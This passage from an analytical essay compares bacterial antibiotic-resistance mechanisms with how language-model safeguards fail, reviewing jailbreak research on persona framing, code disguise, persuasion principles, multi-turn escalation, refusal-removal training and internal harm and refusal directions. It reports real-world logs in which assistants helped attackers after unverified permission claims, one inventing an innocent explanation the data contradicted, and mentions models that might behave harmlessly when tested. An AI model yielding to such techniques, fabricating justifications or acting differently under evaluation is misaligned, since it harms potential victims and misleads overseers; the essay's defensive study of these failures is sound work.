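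Sun and colleagues acknowledge that organisms can tolerate individual failures, while one failure of an advanced AI system might be irreversible. They also want a single system to keep improving, whereas evolution works through competition and turnover in a population. Their proposal allows for attackers who plan, though, because the simulated attacks could come from people or from models that plan.

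### Blind variation and planned attacks

The best-known evidence that mutations are blind comes from an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. As Mesoudi (2007) recounts in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, they grew many separate colonies of bacteria and then exposed each one to a virus. If the virus had caused the resistance, all the colonies should have had similar levels of it. Instead, some had many resistant bacteria and others had few or none, as expected if resistance came from chance mutations before the exposure, since an early mutation leaves many resistant descendants.

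Attackers can plan their jailbreaks, whereas microbes mutate without foresight. Critics of evolutionary theories of culture stress the same difference, arguing that Darwin's ideas can't explain how culture changes because people plan. Mesoudi replies that planning doesn't let people reliably foresee the future. Thomas Edison, for example, intended the phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music. Evolution is also less blind than the critics suppose. Starved *E. coli* mutate faster, which makes both helpful and harmful mutations more likely.

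Mesoudi admits that people can imagine situations that have never occurred, which biological evolution cannot do, and that evolutionary models of culture need to account for foresight. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects the view that cultural variation is blind, but denies that this invalidates an evolutionary account. The critics are therefore right that foresight separates people from biological evolution, and the open question is which conclusions depend on that difference.

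The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known differences between two compared things the "negative analogy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. Such a difference undermines some conclusions but not others. A firefighter can choose between water and foam without knowing whether lightning or an arsonist started the fire, because the choice depends on what is burning. An insurer predicting next year's fires does need to know about the arsonist, because he may read about the new sprinklers and choose a building without them.

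The four microbial classes describe how resistance works, regardless of how it arose. In the same way, a disguised request that a filter fails to recognise is a case of target alteration whether the attacker planned the disguise, found it by accident or found it with an automatic search.

A disguised request has to stay clear enough for the model to answer, just as a mutated drug target still has to function, and an attacker who plans still faces this trade-off. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) reports a test of it with seven language models and 700 examples of disguised COVID-19 misinformation, graded into five levels of disguise. Heavier disguise made the text harder to detect but also harder to understand. The results all came from language models, so human readers might do better or worse.

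The comparison is less reliable for predicting how common each class of attack will be or how soon an attack will succeed. An attacker who knows that a filter reads one message at a time can go straight to splitting a task across messages, so the share of microbial resistance in each class can't be used to predict the share of jailbreaks in that class. If a suitable mutation occurs once in a billion cell divisions, a population that goes through a billion divisions will produce about one on average. We can't estimate attackers' successes from the number of attempts in the same way, because each failed attempt may improve the next.

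An attacker can also hide a working attack and wait, whereas a bacterium doesn't hide its resistance during a laboratory test. Williams-King and colleagues point out that malicious software often behaves harmlessly when it detects an analyst's test machine, and they warn that an AI model could do something similar. A person with a working jailbreak can leave it unused through months of testing, so a period without observed attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

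### Spelling changes after a ban

Around April 2012, Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and some users began to respell them. In *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied 2,416,259 posts from January 2011 to November 2014, which contained 17 restricted tags and 672 respelled variants. They measured how much each variant differed from the original tag by counting the fewest character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other.

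For comparison, they took 4,043 posts with the same tags or variants from Twitter, which had no such restrictions.

| | Instagram | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one variant | 51.9% | 15.0% |
| Change in use of variants after Instagram's ban | Up 13.1 percentage points | No significant change |

Variants three or four characters away from the original also became more common on Instagram over time. On Twitter, only 23 of the 608 posts with a variant used one that differed by more than one character. The two sites had different users, and the researchers could not search for Instagram's banned tags directly, so they may have missed some variants. Still, Instagram's ban is the most likely cause of the difference.

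The Twitter figures suggest that some respellings would have existed without a ban, just as some of Luria and Delbrück's bacteria were resistant before they were exposed to the virus. The ban may have favoured those respellings. But variants further from the original spelling were rare on Twitter, which fits deliberate evasion better than the selection of ordinary misspellings.

Newcomers drove much of the change. They used the most altered spellings and tended to return to standard ones the longer they stayed, while newer arrivals moved the community further from the standard. This looks like change in a population, where the whole shifts although its members don't. A less biological explanation, which Stewart and colleagues acknowledge, is that some "newcomers" may have been banned users with new accounts, who had learned to be more careful.

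Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) followed individual users more closely in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, a study of an online gaming platform popular with children. They collected 2,040,839 chat messages from 105,214 users in four games. Roblox's filter had masked some or all of the text in 88,273 of these messages. The researchers then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had already caught at least once. These users respelled the blocked words, replaced them or spread them over several messages, and some tried one version after another to learn what would get through.

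The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose users with blocked messages and stopped reading once they found no new patterns. It does show people changing their wording in direct response to a block, which the Instagram data could not. The filter made this easier by showing users what it had masked, whereas a bacterium gets no comparable information from a drug about which mutation would help.

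### Shared genes and shared jailbreaks

Bacteria often pass resistance genes to one another on plasmids. Adegoke, Karim and colleagues (2026) write in *Advancements in Technologies Targeting Horizontal Gene Transfer Routes to Control Drug Resistance* that a single plasmid can carry genes for resistance to several drugs and that some plasmids pass between many species. Antibiotic use greatly speeds up gene transfer, possibly enough to make treatment fail during a single infection.

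Sharing jailbreaks has a similar effect. Someone who could not have invented a technique can copy it, and some techniques work on models from several companies, much as some plasmids work in several species. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

The comparison weakens when jailbreaks are shared publicly. A plasmid has to reach each new cell physically, while thousands of people can read a post on the day it appears. Readers may also understand why the technique works and improve it. This suggests that jailbreaks should spread faster than resistance genes, but the developer can read the post too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. If the company runs the model itself, the fix protects every copy in use. Doctors who identify a resistance gene still have to find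 a drug that works, and according to Adegoke and colleagues, cutting back on antibiotics does not reliably reverse resistance. Models with public weights are closer to the medical case, because their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

How far a jailbreak spreads therefore depends on what its finder decides to do with it. The finder may publish it, report it, sell it or keep it secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies make reporting unattractive. Several companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to weapons, but require a non-disclosure agreement that may prevent the finder from warning another company with the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks does not require one.

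Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend year-round reporting, published standards for judging severity and narrower agreements. They would later like an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. People who found a jailbreak would keep it private for a limited time while every affected company prepared a fix, and could then publish their work. This remedy comes from computer security and has no equivalent for plasmids, which spread without anyone deciding to share them.

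## Whether the four classes can be told apart inside a model

A transcript often does not show whether a model missed the harm in a request or recognised it and answered anyway, and only the first is target alteration. Researchers can look for the difference in the model's internal activity, where one pattern tracks whether a request is harmful and another tracks whether the model will refuse it. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from models with public weights, most of them small.

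### What each class predicts

With the request as the microbe and refusal training as the drug, the four classes should leave these traces:

| Class | Recognition of harm | Signal to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Inactivation | Strong | Missing |
| Target alteration | Weak | Weak, because the model has recognised nothing to refuse |
| Bypass | Weak, because no single request is forbidden | Weak |
| Reduced accumulation | Strong | Too weak when the answer begins |

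The two measurements can therefore sort failures into two pairs at best, though further checks could split each pair. One check is to make a plain request in a new conversation. A model that has lost its refusal training will answer it, while a model whose safeguard has only lost influence should refuse. Telling disguise from bypass requires reading the requests.

### How researchers measure a direction

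A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. To find a direction for harm, researchers give the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the numbers over each set, and subtract:

*v* = mean activity on harmful prompts − mean activity on harmless prompts

They then scale *v* to length 1 and score each prompt by how far its activity extends along *v*. To calculate the score, they multiply each number in the activity by the matching number in *v* and add the results. Some studies also divide by the length of the activity, so the score always lies between −1 and 1.

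Suppose a model had two numbers per token instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with a mean of (5, 6). Two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and the average harmless one scores 2.8. A disguised harmful request that gives (3, 2) scores 3.4, which is close to the harmless average.

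Subtraction gives a direction even if the two sets of prompts differ in style as well as harm, so researchers also have to show that the direction affects what the model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed this for refusal in 13 open chat models. Erasing one direction stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

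Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that whether this direction stands for harm or refusal depends on where it is measured. Other researchers had often assumed that it stood for both. At the last token of the request, activity grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model had wrongly accepted or refused it. A few tokens later, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn, activity grouped by whether the model would refuse. The same subtraction therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second.

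To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Shifting the models' internal activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

A reader of their forum post about the work objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow and mainly produce the wording of refusals. According to the post, harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A low harm score may therefore mean only that the researchers built the harmfulness direction from other kinds of harm.

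### Where three kinds of attack fall

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the two directions to compare three families of jailbreak: persona framing, rewriting and code disguise. The team, from Microsoft and two Chinese universities, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They built the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then scored successful jailbreaks.

The choice of layer matters. In Llama the two directions largely overlap around layer 12 of 32 and come apart in the late layers, so the team made its main comparison at layer 27. They also built a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers, to see whether recognition changes once the model starts writing. These are the results for Llama:

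| Prompt | Recognition of harm in the request | Signal to refuse before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Harmless request | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Persona framing | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting | Lower than for harmless requests | Active | Strong |
| Code disguise | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

Code disguise fits the prediction for target alteration. Persona framing shows the pattern expected of inactivation, in which the safeguard is disabled. But the model still had its refusal training and still refused plain requests, which rules out inactivation and leaves reduced accumulation as the only one of the four classes that could describe persona framing.

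Rewriting fits less well. It lowered recognition, as a disguise should, but the signal to refuse stayed active and the model complied anyway. This result does not fit one of Chua and colleagues' summary statements, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. They cite later work in which refusal involves more than one direction, so a prompt may score high on this one and still not trigger a refusal. Two kinds of disguise that belong in the same microbial class therefore had different effects inside the model.

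The pattern is also less clear in Qwen. Code disguise again resembled harmless prompts, but persona framing and rewriting both scored moderate to high on both directions. Chua and colleagues say the patterns carry over to Qwen, which seems to overstate the similarity. They found similar sets of directions in three more model families, but the separation between harm and refusal in the prompt varied by family.

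Perhaps the most useful finding is that a model that missed the harm in a rewritten request still detected it in its own reply, much as an output filter can catch what an input filter missed. By then it had begun to comply, and Chua and colleagues think the signal to refuse came too late to change the response. They measured each family's signal at the point in the answer where it peaked, which probably makes the recovery look stronger than it was on average.

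### Tying recognition to refusal

The team then trained models to activate both directions together, so that recognising harm would lead to refusal. For a harmful prompt with a harm score *h* and a refusal score *r*, the training penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − *h*) + max(0, 0.5 − *r*)

A prompt that scores 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal incurs a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the missing refusal. Harmless prompts incur a penalty for activating either direction. The same rule applies while the model writes its answer. Further terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its behaviour on harmless prompts close to what it was.

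Chua and colleagues tested the result against four attack methods. They call their measure attack success, but it is a judge model's average harmfulness rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
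| Code disguise | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

The method also worked on larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, it brought the first three attacks below 0.01 and cut code disguise from 0.688 to 0.242. Refusals of harmless requests stayed about level or fell on the two small models but rose from about 3% to 15% on one of the two tests for Qwen-2.5-72B.

The training improved defence against code disguise least on the small models. This is the best sign that the measurements reveal something real, because the training strengthens recognition that already exists, and code disguise leaves little of it to strengthen. The drop for rewriting is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because ordinary refusal training on the same harmful prompts lowered its score on Llama to 0.047, slightly below what the new method achieved. The ordinary training also more than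 doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests on one test and made code disguise more successful.

The four methods tested did not include the persona attacks that had produced strong recognition without refusal. This omission is surprising because the training seems best suited to those attacks. Nested fiction is the closest substitute.

### Role play and long conversations

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined role play more closely in three model families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same role play. This is a better control than comparing two unrelated sets of prompts, because the paired requests differ in little except the harm.

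They compared the harmful–harmless difference without role play, *r*, with the difference under role play, *d*:

score = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A score near 1 means role play left the difference about as strong as before, and a score near 0 means little of it remains in its original direction. In the made-up model, if *r* is (3, 4) and role play shrinks the difference to (1, 0.5), the score is (3 + 2) / 25, or 0.2.

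When role play overcame a refusal, the difference stayed strong at the request but shrank at the first tokens of the model's answer. Where the researchers could compare the two outcomes, it was weaker when the model complied than when it still refused. Reversing selected internal changes brought refusals back, so those changes help cause the compliance. A part of the role play that had little effect alone could also have a substantial effect when combined with others.

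These results make reduced accumulation a better fit for role play than it seemed from transcripts alone. The objection was that competing instructions might outweigh a full-strength refusal signal. Here the signal was weaker where the answer began, like an intact drug at too low a concentration. The match is still uncertain, because competing instructions could also weaken the signal.

The internal evidence on long conversations counts against classing them as reduced accumulation, although they were the more obvious candidate for it. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined an attack that escalates gradually. By the last turn, the model's activity while giving the harmful answer was closer to its activity on benign text than on harmful text. Including more of the earlier conversation changed how the model represented the answer.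 The suggested explanation is that no single turn looks harmful enough to move the model's activity out of the benign region.

That is a failure of recognition, so this kind of escalation looks more like target alteration than a safeguard losing strength. In HARC, by contrast, recognition returned strongly during the answer under persona framing and rewriting.

None of these experiments measured the two signals as an ordinary conversation grew longer, or after a summary dropped an instruction. They also did not test bypass by splitting a task into requests that were each permitted. Two of the four classes therefore lack a direct internal test.

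### When someone removes the refusal training

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) tested inactivation more directly. It compared three ways of removing refusal from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: rewarding harmful answers, training on examples of harmful answers, and editing out the internal pattern linked to refusal. All three made the models comply with nearly everything. The researchers then asked the altered models to judge harmful requests, including whether each broke safety policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse it.

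| How the model lost its refusals | Qwen's judgement of harm | Llama's judgement of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding harmful answers | About as good as before | About as good as before |
| Editing out the refusal pattern | Partly degraded | Almost as good as before |
| Training on harmful examples | Collapsed | Collapsed |

Recognition clearly survives only in the first row, whereas the carry-over view predicts that it survives in every row. A model that has lost its judgement of harm along with its refusals could look like an intact model facing a disguised request on the two internal measurements. One would need the model's history to tell that the failure was inactivation.

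Zhao and colleagues got a more favourable result: hostile retraining left the internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. The studies may not conflict, because Kabir and Tiganj asked the models for a judgement, while Zhao and colleagues measured internal activity. A model trained to imitate harmful answers may give bad judgements and still represent harm internally. However, Kabir and Tiganj also found that training on harmful examples changed the models' internal activity more than the other two methods did.

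They also told the altered models to reflect on safety before answering, and rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. In the models that had been rewarded for harmful answers, the score fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and to 2.7 for Llama. Kabir and Tiganj say that models trained on harmful examples hardly responded to the instruction. That fits Qwen's score, which fell from 4.8 to 4.1, but Llama's fell from 4.9 to 2.5, about as far as in the rewarded version. The reminder evidently worked on Llama despite its poor stated judgement.

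### Evidence for a shared mechanism

*JailbreakLens* (2024) concluded that different jailbreak strategies share one core mechanism, making harmful requests seem less harmful to the model, though to different degrees. If that were true in general, nearly every jailbreak would be target alteration.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found a different kind of overlap. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on four open models and, for the effective ones, measured how each type shifted the model's activity. They then subtracted one type's shift from the activity produced by successful jailbreaks of several types. Average success fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the type and the model. Subtracting a random shift of the same size left average success between 57% and 71%. The effect held across both of the training causes that Wei and colleagues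 proposed, and also for requests split into pieces within one message.

If one correction works against several kinds of attack, that is some evidence against any scheme that needs separate mechanisms, but it doesn't prove that the attacks work in the same way. A doctor can lower a fever without knowing which infection caused it, and pushing a model's activity back towards refusal may work however the refusal was lost.

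Ball and colleagues also found that effective jailbreaks usually lowered the model's perception of harm, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak worked, so lower perceived harm can't be the whole explanation. One of their two measures of harm used the token at the end of the instruction, where activity also reflects the decision to refuse, so it may have mixed perceived harm with refusal. They repeated the analysis with an average over the whole prompt to reduce this problem.

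### Detecting jailbreaks from internal activity

A detector can catch jailbreaks without identifying their class. Wei Zhao, Zhe Li and Jun Sun (2025), in *SoK: a Comprehensive Causality Analysis Framework*, trained detectors on the internal activity of three open models, using examples from two attack methods, and tested them on four. Their best detector caught every jailbreak with few false alarms. The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which look quite unlike most jailbreaks.

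Their survey uses a single axis running from harmful to benign, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the separation in HARC. It places the parts of the model most important for safety in layers 2 to 12, whereas harm and refusal separate most clearly in Llama's late layers. Both findings can be true if a model detects harmful content in early layers and determines its response in later ones.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) reports a signal inside eight models that distinguishes jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Some of the models had never had safety training and one had lost its refusals, so the signal can't depend on refusal training. It may partly reflect the unusual form of the jailbreaks, most of which used personas or instructions to ignore the rules. In the model without refusals, skipping the layers with the strongest signal stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks,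 counting garbled replies as stopped, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got normal answers.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and found that successful jailbreaks formed a group separate from both harmless and refused inputs. This is evidence against the idea that a jailbreak simply makes a harmful request look harmless to the model.

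Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, bears more directly on the four classes because it measures the model's recognition of harm. It was right on 75% of persuasion attacks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, so recognition evidently survived most of those attacks. Persuasion is a form of rewriting, but in HARC, rewriting pushed Llama's recognition of harm below its level for harmless requests. The two results could both be right, since the attacks and models differ, but a developer can't assume that a given family of attacks alters the target in every model.

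## What has no counterpart on the other side

Users can sometimes persuade a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. This is the clearest kind of safeguard failure with no microbial equivalent, because persuasion cannot stop penicillin from damaging a cell wall. In the other direction, bacteria can pump drugs out or lie dormant until treatment ends, and neither defense has a close parallel among safeguard failures.

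### Persuasion

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested ordinary persuasion on three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every test asked for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers took seven principles of persuasion from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team. For each principle they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

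Another model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed well with those of two human raters. Average compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasion prompts.

| Principle | What the user relies on | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to an expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | An easier request that the model has already met | 47% | 83% |
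| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done first | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people's example | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. In one of the most extreme cases, described in Penn Today, an appeal to shared identity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance on a single substance from 6% to 66%.

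Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each prompt. The control column supports this warning, since compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% even though the models and substances were the same throughout. That gap is slightly wider than any principle produced.

The researchers also chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused in a pilot test. Responses to such borderline requests are probably the easiest to change, so the 16-point rise may not apply to requests that models refuse every time.

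In the team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), persuasion raised the compliance of an older model, GPT-4o mini, from about a third to 72%. Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* takes the smaller effect in 2026 as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That may be right, but one of the preliminary study's requests, to insult the user, was much milder, so the requests differed as well as the models.

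Commitment had the largest effect, but it is the least clear case of persuasion because it resembles a short gradual escalation. Evidence from inside models suggests that gradual escalation works partly because the model fails to recognise harm. With praise or a shared identity, the user still asks for the same substance, and the models sometimes identified the persuasion in their written reasoning. That doesn't show they recognised the harm, but Zhao and colleagues, using their detector, found that one model still recognised harm under most persuasion attacks.

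### Claims of permission

Real attackers often use simpler methods. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published *Keep going bro you've got this*, an analysis of logs from AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had exposed the logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos reports that the attacker usually just claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated disguises.

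Talos gives no count of attempts or refusals, so "most of the time" is not a success rate. The logs also come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and more careful attackers may work differently. Still, the logs are evidence of what attackers do in practice, which laboratory tests can't provide.

One operator was building a system that would email tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. When the operator brought up legality, the AI assistant distinguished between cleaning up a company's own mailing list and writing to strangers, and described the plan as close to phishing. The operator disputed the law, and the assistant gave some ground but kept its main objection. Then the operator claimed that the recipients had once been users of the site, and the assistant completely reversed its judgement, although it had no evidence for the claim. It also came up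 with an innocent explanation for why the lists bore other companies' names, which the operator had not suggested and the data contradicted.

Some models refused to test a company's systems without written authorisation, and one kept objecting to an attacker's claims of ownership, although it had already built the basic tool. Another attacker was asked for written authorisation in one conversation but got help in others just by claiming to own the site.

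A safeguard can't ignore claims of permission, because permission is often a good reason to help. In one set of logs, the model cooperated with what appears to be a legitimate researcher looking for security flaws within limits a company had set.

Target alteration comes closest to describing a false claim of permission, because the claim changes a request's apparent purpose, which is one of the features a safeguard detects. But a laboratory can find the mutation in an altered gyrase, whereas a false claim may be word for word the same as a true one. Even a filter that interpreted every disguised request correctly could not tell from the text who owns a server.

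Target alteration fits flattery even less well, because praise doesn't affect whether a substance is dangerous. Persuasion could instead be classed as inactivation that lasts for a single conversation, much as bacteria that modify gentamicin leave the next dose intact until their enzymes reach it. That definition would also include role play and conflicting instructions, so the class would cover nearly every prompt that changes a model's response.

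Reduced accumulation may describe some cases of persuasion, if persuasion weakens the signal to refuse as role play seems to. But it fits the email case poorly. The assistant had already stated its objection and held to it through an argument about the law, and then a new supposed fact changed its answer.

All these attempts run into the same difficulty. Reasons and social cues can't affect whether a drug molecule binds to its target, but they can affect whether a model refuses, because refusal depends on how the model interprets the conversation, and the person making the harmful request writes part of that conversation. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text how people respond to social cues, and that later training rewards them for being polite and cooperative. This explanation is close to competing objectives, which also doesn't fit clearly into any of the microbial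 classes.

Other cases in the logs fit the microbial classes well. In one example of bypass in the narrow sense, a model refused and the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task.

### Success by repetition

Because models choose their words partly at random, a request that a model usually refuses may occasionally succeed if someone keeps repeating it.

In microbiology, repeated attempts would belong with the supply of mutations. A large population of bacteria produces more mutants than a small one, but its size does not determine whether a mutant destroys the drug or pumps it out. Likewise, the number of attempts helps explain why one eventually succeeded, but not how the safeguard failed. Listing repetition as a fifth mechanism would mix two kinds of explanation, as Xu and colleagues' list of techniques does.

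The comparison with mutation is flawed, though, because a resistant mutant passes its resistance to its descendants, while succeeding once does not make an identical request more likely to succeed again, and it may well fail the next time. Mutation is a better match for an attacker who varies the wording and keeps whatever works. Pure repetition is more like the survival of persisters, bacteria that withstand a drug without inherited resistance.

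### Pumping the drug out

Efflux pumps use energy to expel drugs that have already entered the cell. Siasat and Blair (2023) report in *Microbial Primer* that the pumps also remove dyes, metals and detergents. The pump family that matters most in Gram-negative infections can expel such varied substances because its binding pockets are flexible enough to hold very different molecules. A true counterpart would use energy or effort to remove many different kinds of safeguards after they had entered the system.

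Compaction, in which software replaces a long session with a summary, comes closest to an efflux pump because it can remove many kinds of instruction that had already taken effect. But a pump selects the drug and carries it out, whereas compaction doesn't single out the instruction for removal. The model writing the summary has limited space for what seems important and often omits the instruction. The model that continues the work receives only the summary, so the instruction doesn't enter its input. This is closer to a bacterium with too few porins than to one with a pump.

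Compaction does use computing power, but it uses it to shorten the text, and losing an instruction along the way takes no extra effort. An instruction that remains in a long session but receives less attention is even less like a pumped-out drug, because nothing has removed it.

A universal jailbreak is broad, as a pump is, because one technique works across many harmful requests. But a pump protects one bacterium from many drugs, while a universal jailbreak helps many requests get past the same safeguards. If the request corresponds to the microbe, this is more like one resistance gene that works in many species. Some jailbreaks also work on models from several companies, which is closer to resisting several drugs. Even these jailbreaks do not expel anything, and the safeguard is still in place when the next request arrives.

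How serious this gap looks depends on the list of resistance mechanisms. In the four classes used here, reduced accumulation has an AI counterpart because poor entry alone is enough for a match. Reygaert's list counts efflux as a separate class, so one of its four classes would have no good AI counterpart.

### Target protection

Target protection, in which a protein rescues the target from the drug, superficially resembles persuasion. Ero and colleagues point out that the protein FusB attaches to a different region of its target than the drug fusidic acid does, and that there is no evidence that it physically pushes the drug away. Persuasive text similarly leaves the harmful part of the request unchanged and acts from elsewhere in the conversation.

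Target protection ends when the protective protein is gone, and two of Wei and colleagues' attacks likewise mostly stopped working without their conflicting instructions. But a disguised attack also stops working when someone removes the disguise, so this test can't distinguish protection from target alteration.

Reviewers recognise a type of protection in which a protein changes the target's shape so that the target keeps working with the drug still attached. Chua and colleagues' measurements of persona framing in Llama look rather similar, because the signals for harm and refusal were both strong while the model was giving the harmful answer. However, they explain this by the refusal signal coming too late, and nothing comparable to the protein's change to the target has happened to the request.

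Target protection therefore partly matches persuasion, and is perhaps the closest match. This doesn't support the view that the four classes carry over to AI safeguards, because target protection doesn't fit easily into those classes itself.

### Tolerance and persistence

Bacteria can also survive a drug without being resistant to it. *Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence* (Balaban, Helaine and colleagues, 2019) set out the standard terms after a workshop of 121 researchers. Tolerance is the ability of a whole population to survive treatment for longer with no rise in the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the usual measure of resistance. Researchers measure tolerance by the minimum time a drug takes to kill 99% of the population.

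Persistence is tolerance in only part of a population, generally less than 0.1% of it, according to Roch, Ducrocq and Jacquier (2025), in *Recent advances in the understanding, detection and therapeutic targeting of bacterial recalcitrance*. The drug kills most cells quickly and the rest, the persisters, slowly. In a simplified form of Balaban and colleagues' model, the share of the original population still alive after time *t* is

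(1 − α) × e^(−*at*) + α × e^(−*bt*)

where α is the share of persisters at the start, *a* is the rate at which the drug kills ordinary cells, and *b* is the much lower rate at which it kills persisters. Suppose that one cell in 1,000 is a persister, and that the drug cuts the number of ordinary cells tenfold every hour but the number of persisters tenfold only every ten hours. After six hours, a population that began with a million cells has about one ordinary cell left and about 250 persisters.

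If persisters grow again after treatment, their descendants are as susceptible as the original population. Joseph Bigger, who named persisters in 1944, wrote that "persisters are not resisters", as *Eradication of Drug-Tolerant Mycobacterium tuberculosis 2022* recounts.

Many tolerant cells are dormant, meaning they have stopped growing and their metabolism has slowed greatly. Balaban and colleagues explain that drugs that kill bacteria do so by corrupting their targets, which then generate toxic products. If a cell is hardly using the target, the drug does less damage. Dormancy falls outside the four classes because the drug can be intact, present and bound to an unchanged target. Nothing else has taken over the target's function either, since the dormant cell can do without it for a while.

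AI safeguards have no obvious equivalent of this kind of survival. Balaban and colleagues define persistence only for drugs that kill, and a refusal does not destroy a request, because the user can send the same words again a minute later. In this respect safeguards resemble drugs that only stop growth. Another difference is that a course of antibiotics ends, whereas a filter normally checks requests for as long as the system is running.

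Keeping a working jailbreak secret until testing is over resembles dormancy, but the delay hides the jailbreak from the developer without helping it survive the safeguard, which it can already get past. If the model is the microbe instead, the nearest case is a model that behaves harmlessly when it detects a test, which Williams-King and colleagues warn about. Such a model would keep working normally during the test, while a dormant bacterium nearly shuts down.

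Repeated requests are a better match for spontaneous persistence, in which a few growing cells enter the protected state by chance. Balaban and colleagues distinguish this from persistence triggered by stress, most often starvation. A request that succeeds by chance has the same wording as the failed ones, much as a persister can have the same genes as the cells that die, and its success doesn't make the next attempt more likely to work. The outcomes differ, because a persister only survives until the drug is gone, while the successful request is answered with the safeguard still running.

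Researchers are also unsure how much persistence matters in patients. Roch and colleagues cite a study of infected mice in which persistence did not explain why antibiotics worked poorly. Scarce nutrients had slowed growth and made the whole bacterial population more tolerant. Tolerance is easy to miss because tolerant bacteria look normal in tests based on the MIC, according to *Antibiotic tolerance and persistence in clinical isolates of Escherichia coli*.

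### Biofilms

A biofilm is a community of microbes living in a sticky material they produce, usually attached to a surface such as a catheter or heart valve. Sionov and Steinberg (2022) report in *Targeting the Holy Triangle of Quorum Sensing, Biofilm Formation, and Antibiotic Resistance* that bacteria in biofilms can be 100 to 1,000 times more tolerant of antibiotics than the same bacteria living freely.

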